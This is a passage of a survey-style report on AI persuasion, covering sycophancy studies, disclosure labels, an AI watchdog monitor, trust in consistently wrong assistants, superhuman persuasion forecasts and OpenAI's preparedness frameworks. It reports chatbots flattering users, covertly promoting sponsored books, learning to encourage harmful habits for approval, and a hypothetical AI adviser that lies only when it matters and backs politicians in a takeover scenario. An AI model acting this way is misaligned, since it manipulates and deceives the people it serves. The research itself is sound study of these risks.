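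*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories from 38 students in the United States, who made an average of 90 queries each to a study chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

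| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Estimated change with past conversations (points) | Estimated change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Each memory profile summarized a student's conversations and came with an instruction to personalize the reply. That instruction may account for part of the large increases in agreement. Conversations with no information about the student also raised agreement in three of the models, by up to 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. How well a model understood the student's personality had no significant effect, so these models may have become more agreeable without working out what each student wanted to hear.

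Knowledge of the user mattered more for politics. The students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Past conversations did not bring the explanations closer to a student's views overall, but they did when the model could infer those views accurately. When the inference was very accurate, the match was a quarter to half a point better on a four-point scale than with no inference.

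How a system stores memories can matter even more. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the one that fitted the user's belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time with Mem0, a commercial memory system that saves short notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

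The notes often recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. With accurate notes, the model correctly answered many questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. This kind of agreement has a fairly simple remedy, unlike the behavior that approval training produced in the simulations.

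OpenAI reported in 2025 that the memory feature in its own product had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

These studies show that many models already adjust their agreement to the user, but none shows that a deployed assistant has learned to single out susceptible users. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. An overall rate would hide this difference. A developer could look for targeting by sending the same question with many different user profiles and comparing the replies, especially those to people whom harmful encouragement would hurt most.

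## Whether knowing that it is AI protects people

Developers can test an assistant with many user profiles, but users see only the replies to their own messages. To protect themselves, users have to recognize an attempt to influence them and resist it. Many proposals for regulation assume that people will do this better if they know they are dealing with an AI.

### Persuasion knowledge and the steps of resistance

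In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people learn to cope with advertising and sales talk. People form beliefs, called persuasion knowledge, about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. For example, a shopper who knows that salespeople earn commission may give less weight to "this one is very popular" from a salesperson than from a friend.

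Persuasion knowledge protects the user of a chatbot only if the user completes four steps:

1. Notice the source, meaning that the text comes from an AI and perhaps who runs it.
2. See an aim, such as winning support for a policy or selling a book.
3. Judge the aim unwelcome. Someone who has asked for help to quit smoking may want the assistant to be persuasive.
4. Discount correctly, by giving less weight to slanted claims without rejecting sound ones.

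Telling more users that they are talking to an AI adds little protection if few of them see that it has an aim. Suppose, as an invented example, that 98% of users know they are talking to an AI, 30% of those see an aim, 70% of those find it unwelcome, and this last group is persuaded half as much as it would be otherwise. The average persuasive effect then falls by 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 10.3%. If a label informed the remaining 2% of users, the reduction would be only 10.5%. If the aim were revealed instead, so that 95% of the users who know it is an AI saw the aim, the reduction would be 32.6%.

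### Authorship labels on written messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes and allowing drug imports, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They chose issues that people rarely discuss, on which a message is more likely to persuade, because a label can reduce persuasion only if the message persuades.

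Each participant read one message about a policy. The researchers randomly attributed it to an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Most participants believed the labels (94.6% of those with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label). Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Across all the groups, support rose by an average of 9.74 points after participants read the message. This increase was not measured against people who read nothing, but the comparisons between labels are randomized.

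| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The first comparison matters most for policy, since a labeling law would leave human writing unlabeled. Its interval rules out the AI label reducing the average rise by more than about 18% (1.73 / 9.74). It could still have a small effect relative to a human label, and older participants responded significantly less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

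The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. The messages also relied on evidence and logic, which are equally sound whoever presents them. The 2025 preprint suggests that labels might matter more for personal or human-sounding appeals, because their persuasiveness depends more on who is speaking.

### Less trust without less persuasion

An AI label can make people think worse of an author without making the author's argument less effective. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the people and organizations that used it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy even though they rated them as accurate and fair. A reader may likewise distrust the author of an article about rent control but still remember its figures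 and change their mind.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and influence in the same experiment. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Depending on the group, a banner above the chat identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships. A control group saw no banner.

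The plain AI banner made no detectable difference. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But it had no statistically significant effect on participants' belief that they had been in the right, which fell by 0.08 standard deviations (interval −0.19 to 0.03), or on their intention to repair the relationship, which rose by 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17).

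The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The fall in performance trust was barely larger than the fall in people's belief that they were right, and the intervals are consistent with a small benefit. Still, none of the banners clearly reduced influence. Participants also felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, which may be why the flattery kept working.

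Labeling content as AI-generated has reduced its influence in some other settings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the image removes the evidence. Whether an argument about flood defenses is sound doesn't depend on its origin in this way.

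Some evidence on text also favors labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, though these ratings don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more if they thought they were talking to a human. Knowing the source would have made these people less open to a correction, which is a failure of the fourth step.

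### Disclosing the aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared disclosing the source with disclosing the aim. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. The model used the information prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and had no information about what participants had seen.

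One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The last group's card also disclosed the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion and hide its goal, the position it would defend and the methods it would use.

| Disclosure | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI identity | 13.1 |
| AI identity, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

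After adjustment, the identity label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). It probably had little effect because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Also disclosing the aim reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). Participants who knew the aim were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, argued back more in their heads, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

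The card revealed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered. Learning that a chatbot will conceal its goal may arouse more suspicion than learning the goal itself. Participants also had to stay for two rounds of messages, whereas real users might close the window as soon as they saw the card, which would protect them further.

A more general warning can also reduce AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, this kind of warning reduced the change in political attitudes by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would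 take. The reduction was 3.50 points for them and 3.23 points for those given only the general warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The estimate of "about half" is less secure than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the same results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. The two calculations probably weight the issues differently, but both show a significant benefit. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, whereas in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment trust fell but influence did not clearly fall. A survey that finds growing distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that people have become harder to persuade.

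Disclosure was less effective in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as "sponsored". Participants picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that placed those books near the top, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned participants about the promotion and marked the books as sponsored, the share with the chatbot was 55.5%.

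The reduction of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. But many participants still did not notice the steering. Even with labels and a warning, participants averaged only 35% on a measure of how accurately they could identify the promoted books.

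Others may have seen the promotion and not minded it. After choosing, participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the full experiment, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. People have a clearer reason to object to a campaign that hides its goal than to a sponsored novel, which may still be good.

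### Practice and a second AI

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet a persuader. In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weakened counterarguments could build resistance, much as a vaccine does. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that people need practice with AI failures as well as facts about them. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that such training had robust effects, including some resistance to arguments the training had not covered. This evidence predates chatbots, which can adapt their arguments to the person and mix manipulation with useful help.

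*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared preparing users in advance with giving them help from a second AI. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favored a brand or slipped in something they had not asked for. Some participants learned about such tactics beforehand. For others, a second model checked every reply, and when it detected a tactic, an animated dog alerted them. In half of the groups that received either kind of help, participants also had to respond to a question.

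Participants who had no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who received simple alerts during the conversation followed 53.7%. Those whose alerts required a written response followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no help. Advance preparation also had no significant effect. With only about 30 people per group, these comparisons could easily have missed moderate benefits.

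Participants who received simple alerts did not become better at recognizing manipulation themselves. In every group, the typical participant flagged none of the manipulative replies, and 80% of all participants flagged none. People flagged flattery only 4% of the time, although it produced the highest compliance rate, 77%. The second AI seems to have detected the manipulation for them, so its protection might disappear when it is switched off.

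Monitoring would be harder in everyday use, where most replies are harmless. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 manipulative ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alerts are false. Users would soon learn to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that repeated warnings lose their effect in computer security too, and that mistaken monitors can steer people away from accurate information.

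### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

People might also learn from an assistant's mistakes even if no one warns them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Participants answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer.

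Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The figures measure how often participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| AI's advice on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not reduce the AI's influence. Feedback helped, but people still did not adjust enough. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

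Participants felt least sure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easy. A third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and randomly assigned the feedback. With feedback, an AI that had always been wrong talked 21% of participants out of their correct answer, and one that had always been right did so with 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

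Prior knowledge gives people some protection. Across all four experiments, the AI was about equally persuasive for true and false answers when participants were 50% confident in their own answers. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 points more successful with true answers. But people usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, where this protection is weakest.

Participants in the first experiment noticed that the always-wrong AI made many errors, but they could not tell why. The AI had been instructed to mislead them, yet on a seven-point scale they rated this explanation (5.9) about as likely as honest mistakes (5.7). Someone who thinks the errors are honest mistakes may check the next answer for errors without looking for a consistent slant.

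### Why an assistant is harder to resist than an advertisement

An assistant is useful most of the time, so suspicion is usually wasted. The arithmetic for the second AI also applies to users. If one reply in 100 is slanted, a user who grows suspicious of 5% of the honest replies will be wrong far more often than right, and will lose time and good advice. Trusting the assistant is therefore a sensible habit, but it fails in the rare cases when the assistant pushes a view.

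Users may also be too busy to consider whether an assistant is trying to persuade them. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether consumers infer a motive to persuade depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone finishing a report before a deadline has little capacity to spare, and a motive to persuade does not easily come to mind when the assistant has just fixed a spreadsheet.

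Even an attentive user may see no sign of an aim behind an assistant's advice. An advertisement has a sponsor and a product, but an assistant's sponsored advice sounds the same as its impartial advice. There may also be no hidden instruction to reveal. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models learned to encourage harmful habits because this was rewarded with approval, without any prompt telling them to. A card like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which quotes the chatbot's instructions, would not have revealed the problem.

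Checking every claim takes too long. In the contests with expert persuaders, the AI made about 37 claims in a typical conversation, which would take over an hour to check at two minutes each. Users can check a few, but finding that those are accurate doesn't show that the AI selected its claims fairly. A case for rent control, for example, can consist entirely of true statements and still leave out everything that counts against it.

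### Whether resistance will grow with experience

People learned to recognize advertising's tactics as they saw more of it, which gives some reason for optimism. The experiments also show that people can adjust quickly. Participants who received feedback came to rely less on the always-wrong AI within a few conversations, and in Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Orchinik and Rand's short warning taught people very little about how AI works, so it may mostly have reminded them of what they already knew. If so, news of manipulative chatbots could have a similar effect on the public.

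But experience can also increase trust. In the fourth of the experiments on wrong advice, which gave feedback throughout, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 90% of participants on the last question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. After a year of getting good recipes and working formulas from an assistant, users might trust it just as much on politics or careers, where they find out late or never whether it was right. Advertising tactics also change slowly, whereas developers can update a model overnight, so what users learn about one version may not apply to the next.

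The experiments with feedback lasted only five questions, so they can't show what happens over years. Researchers could test this by repeating the same persuasion experiment every year with new participants, the same issues and an unchanged open model. If the effect shrank, the audience must have become harder to persuade. Commercial models are unsuitable for this because companies withdraw them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4.5 model used in the first three experiments on wrong advice.

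Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group comes closest to such a repetition. They reused a prompt and issues from the *Levers* study more than a year later, again with British participants, and found a shift of 12.6 points. The adjusted effects for these issues in the original study ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. The audience had not become immune, but the later study used a newer model, which may have been more persuasive, and that would hide any growth in resistance.

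A second study could follow the same people for a year and randomly assign some of them to practice with feedback. It should test them with both sound and slanted advice. Suppose participants at first follow 80% of the sound advice and 70% of the slanted advice. If they later follow only 40% of the slanted advice but still follow 80% of the sound advice, they have learned to discount correctly. If they also follow only 50% of the sound advice, the change mostly reflects a general distrust of AI, and they would lose much of the benefit of using an assistant. Comparing heavy and light users without random assignment would not settle whether experience teaches people to discount correctly, because people who trust AI are likely to use it more.

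### What disclosure law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. Knowing this is only the first step in resisting influence, and nearly all participants in their experiment had taken it without a label. The rule is more useful where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a human, as on Reddit in the University of Zurich's covert experiment.

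The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, go further by requiring political advertisements to be recognizable as such and to name their sponsor. People targeted using their personal data must also be told the main criteria used to target them. These rules help with the second step, seeing that a message has an aim, but they do not govern AI chatbots.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that companies disclose a chatbot's aim and instructions, in addition to the disclosure that it is AI, which Article 50 already requires. Because a company could misdescribe its chatbot's purpose, they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Users would still have to judge the aim and discount the chatbot's claims correctly.

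## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this could lead to very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* shows the post with 3.7 million views, and Lee (2023) reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

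Altman gave no date and did not say whom the AI would have to beat or at what task. Later forecasts are often just as vague. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him. In gaming, to one-shot an opponent is to defeat them with a single attack. Musk offered no evidence and named no system that could do this.

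### Three claims under one name

"Superhuman persuasion" can refer to at least three claims, which need very different tests.

| Claim | What a test would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts in short text conversations | Chats with AI or an expert, randomly assigned | AI beat every group of experts tested |
| AI beats the best humans across real settings | Sales, negotiations, campaigns and long relationships, against the best people in each | A few narrow comparisons |
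| AI can persuade almost anyone of almost anything | Attempts on unwilling people with much to lose | No direct test |

The contests by Hackenburg and colleagues support the claim about short conversations, but the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a much broader standard. Writing for the research organization Forethought, Linch counts any attempt to shift someone's beliefs, preferences, feelings, attention or identity in order to get them to do what the persuader wants. This covers deception, building relationships and even inventing ideologies. Linch then distinguishes four levels of ability:

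- the median human
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or top comedians in comedy
- "genuinely superhuman" persuasion, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects

Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional, so AI can beat professionals in a 14-minute chat and still rank below them on this scale. The scale is also demanding because no one person is the best at everything on it. For example, an AI could be a better all-round persuader than any individual and still lose to Kissinger in a negotiation.

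As thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI's 2023 safety framework reserved its highest level of concern for content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is close to persuading almost anyone of almost anything. Existing systems seem far from this. In the shopping experiment, almost four in ten participants did not choose a book that the chatbot promoted, although they had very little to lose by agreeing.

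Average effects from political experiments cannot show whether an AI could persuade almost anyone, because a 13-point shift may leave most opponents still opposed. A direct test would count how many people give in. If "almost anyone" means at least 95% of people, a random sample of 59 would be enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, provided everyone in it gave in, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The sample is small, but ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment that gets people to act against their own interests in serious matters.

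### Practice and feedback

One reason to expect much more persuasive AI is the amount of practice it could get. The professional canvassers in the expert contests had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. If 300 million people used a chatbot every week, and it argued for something in a conversation with one in a thousand of them, it would have 300,000 such conversations a week, about as many as thirty of those canvassers had held in their careers.

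But these conversations are useful practice only if the system learns which ones persuaded the user. Language models learn about people mostly from what people have written and from ratings of replies. A model can learn from these to predict what someone will say without learning how to change what they do. A user who answers "good point" may just be being polite, and the developer rarely finds out what the user did next.

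Developers could pay people to take part in experiments, but measured opinions are noisy, and detecting a gain of 1 percentage point takes more than 10,000 participants. All the conversations in the expert contests combined would have been just short of enough for two such tests. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check a formal proof in seconds, so a model can improve very quickly by trial and error.

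Practicing on other AI systems would be cheaper, but it may teach the wrong skills. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, language models that had to discover their target's values did worse than humans at persuading a perfectly rational program but better at persuading people. A model trained against such a program could become better at planning which facts to reveal without becoming better at persuading people.

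Noisy feedback is still useful when a system can combine it across many conversations. In the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and Tappin, a reward model showed that training directly on changed minds can work, but its gain of 2.3 points for open models was modest compared with an average effect of about 9 points. A company with millions of measured outcomes might do much better, though the study can't show how much.

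The speed of feedback also depends on the goal. An online shop learns within minutes whether a customer bought something. A political campaign sees only the total number of votes, and an adviser may never learn whether a career change was a mistake. If feedback is the main limit, AI should improve fastest at selling and fundraising, and much more slowly at diplomacy or long-term advice.

Existing models may also be more persuasive than most experiments show. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o on arguments in the style of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. When OpenAI had contractors judge the arguments, GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum itself, it placed at about the 98th. If ability follows a normal distribution, the second result is almost 1.3 standard deviations higher than the first.

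This comparison has several problems. The contractors judged how good an argument seemed, while the Reddit users marked comments that had changed their minds. The two groups of human writers also differed. The AI on Reddit used invented identities, which Linch thinks makes the experiment more realistic, because someone using AI for harmful persuasion would lie too. This is a fair point about dishonest campaigns, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far honest arguments could improve.

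### Natural selection and the human standard

People have always needed to win over partners, allies and rivals, so natural selection probably favored skill at persuasion much more than talent for advanced mathematics. Some skeptics conclude that AI will far surpass humans in mathematics and programming long before it does so in persuasion, which is nearly the reverse of the order Altman predicted.

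Natural selection made humans good at persuasion but not as good as possible, just as it favored running without making people as fast as a bicycle. A human persuader has one voice, tires easily and can recall only so many facts mid-conversation. This fits the expert contests, where the AI's advantage seemed to come from speed and volume, not from better individual messages.

Selection also shaped listeners, who had good reason to be wary of strangers with something to gain. Persuasion evolved in person, within groups whose members knew each other. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, helped convince members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by befriending them over a long time. Cult leaders use isolation and group pressure. Neither method is much like sending paragraphs of evidence to a stranger, so beating debaters at that doesn't show that an AI could persuade people in these other ways.

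AI systems can use synthetic voice or video as well as text, and they may be able to recruit people who have the standing or physical presence they lack. Both could bring AI systems closer to matching the best human persuaders in real settings, but the expert contests did not test either.

### Many attempts and scarce attention

A human persuader can hold only a few conversations at once, whereas an AI system can hold millions. It can also return to the same person again and again. How much this helps depends on why earlier attempts failed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

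1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But if 1% of people agree immediately and the rest never will, 100 attempts still persuade only 1%. Real people probably fall in between, and some become more suspicious with each attempt.

Finding someone who can be persuaded is easier than persuading a particular person. If only one listener in 10,000 is willing to do something extreme, an AI that talks to a million people will find about 100 of them. Some people who expect extremely persuasive AI cite users who developed delusions during long chats with existing models. These cases suggest that some users are very susceptible, but they are weak evidence about the typical user, because even a very rare reaction will affect many people among hundreds of millions of users.

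People who fear an AI takeover sometimes imagine a system that supports many ambitious politicians at once, drops the ones who fail and helps the others gain power. They note that several twentieth-century dictators rose from obscurity. Skeptics reply that rivals and institutions respond when someone gains influence in a strange new way, while a software flaw remains exploitable until someone fixes it. The dictators' careers show that such a rise is possible, but not that greater skill could produce one on demand, because they often came to power during wars or economic crises and many others with similar ambitions failed.

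A persuasive AI still has to get people's attention, which Simon argues is much harder than being persuasive, the part he calls "easy". He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. That is a clear saving, but a much smaller one than the low price of AI-written text would suggest.

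Scarce attention limits how many people a campaign can reach but not how strongly it can affect each one, so greater skill would still be valuable. If the same conversations persuaded twice as many people, the cost would fall to between $24 and $38 per persuaded voter.

### Trust earned through useful work

AI could also gain great influence without being especially eloquent, if users trust it and rely on it for information. For example, a politician might have an AI adviser that has been right about budgets and polls for a year. She once ignored its warning about a bridge, and the repairs cost millions. Now it reports that her longest-serving aide is working against her. When she asks for evidence in his favor, the same AI selects and summarizes it. Memos from her staff support the accusation, but the staff used the same AI to write them.

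Her trust in the system would be reasonable. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, the AI is right 99% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

(0.99 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.70) ≈ 42 to 1

These numbers imply that she should always follow the AI, provided its past record is a good guide to the present question. But an AI that was honest except when a lie really mattered would have the same record.

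The quiz experiments with feedback support part of this argument, because an AI that had always been right persuaded far more people than one that had been right half the time. Short contests between strangers don't capture this source of influence, because neither side has time to build a track record. Warnings may also help less here than they did in the experiments on disclosure, since the politician doesn't see an aim to be wary of.

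One objection is that governments already rely on technical advisers, some of whom exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived this. On this view, the problem is that people defer to a competent system, and calling this deference persuasion is misleading. But a human adviser usually serves a few decision-makers, while one AI model could advise a politician, her staff and her opponents. Competing AI systems could expose a false claim if they had access to the evidence, but the politician would have to decide which one to believe, and systems with similar aims might not contradict each other.

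Altman seems to have become more concerned about unintended influence. Accidental AI persuasion worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025. A system could unintentionally slant the views of a very large number of users without being more persuasive than the best humans.

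### Why people read the same results differently

In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark calls the results of the expert contests definitive. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which made the most persuasive models in those contests. He argues that if AI can out-persuade people, whoever controls it can change society. In his view, leaving this ability to the market could make advertising far more effective, while reserving it for governments could help authoritarian ones stay in power.

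The contests are strong evidence about short conversations but much weaker evidence about changing society. But even a moderate advantage in persuasion could matter if one group had it and its opponents did not, so Clark's concern about control does not require AI that can persuade almost anyone.

Clark also quotes the researchers' suggestion that cheap persuasion could help small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court. A better argument would immediately help those representing themselves, because a judge has to read what they submit. But a small charity would still have to find people willing to listen, and well-funded rivals can afford to reach more of them.

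Linch gives the experiments less weight than the apparently small effects of AI persuasion in the world so far, though with moderate uncertainty. But these effects depend on how many people a model reaches and how often it tries to persuade them, as well as on its skill, so a very skilled model that rarely argues for anything would have little visible influence. Linch's estimate could therefore be right about AI's influence so far but too low for what AI could do if someone used it for persuasion.

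Simon accepts that the models are persuasive but expects their influence to be limited because attention is scarce and people are reluctant to change their minds. He also mentions experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did. These results are evidence against a low limit on how much each conversation can persuade someone, even if most voters would never start one.

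The evidence on lasting change is mixed. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the expert contests, most of AI's effect had disappeared after several months. The subjects, models and time spans all differed, so neither result shows how fast persuasion fades in general. But Simon's argument that established views are hard to change seems to hold for some beliefs much more than for others.

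### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Less than two months after Altman's post, OpenAI published its first safety framework for catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical.

On April 15, 2025, the company removed persuasion from the list. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

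- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability closely enough to warn of that harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome would not have been possible with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria. Propaganda existed long before 2021, changes of opinion often fade, and it is hard to connect a shift on a 100-point scale to thousands of deaths. But a manipulated election cannot simply be reversed, and a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests would be new and could easily cause severe harm. The criteria therefore fit today's persuasive AI poorly and the strongest forecasts much better.

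The framework also lists "research categories" for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is not on that list either, which thezvi criticizes. OpenAI's explanation justifies removing persuasion from the tracked risks but not leaving it out of the research categories. The framework does still include one form of persuasion, because the research category for long-range autonomy covers "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information.

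In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The article also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training, which can make a model more persuasive than the version its developer tested.

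OpenAI restored manipulation to its public risk categories in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements, covers "harmful manipulation" as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI defines three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test the model's ability to manipulate beforehand.

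The argument for monitoring is good because laboratory tests can't measure how people use a model or how many people it reaches. Monitoring can also expose a network of accounts that all promote the same candidate. But it detects a problem only after it has begun, and it may miss a model that slightly shifts the views of millions of separate users in one direction. Tests before release could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the previous one.

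In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks sets a level of persuasive skill that could lead to a similar announcement.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

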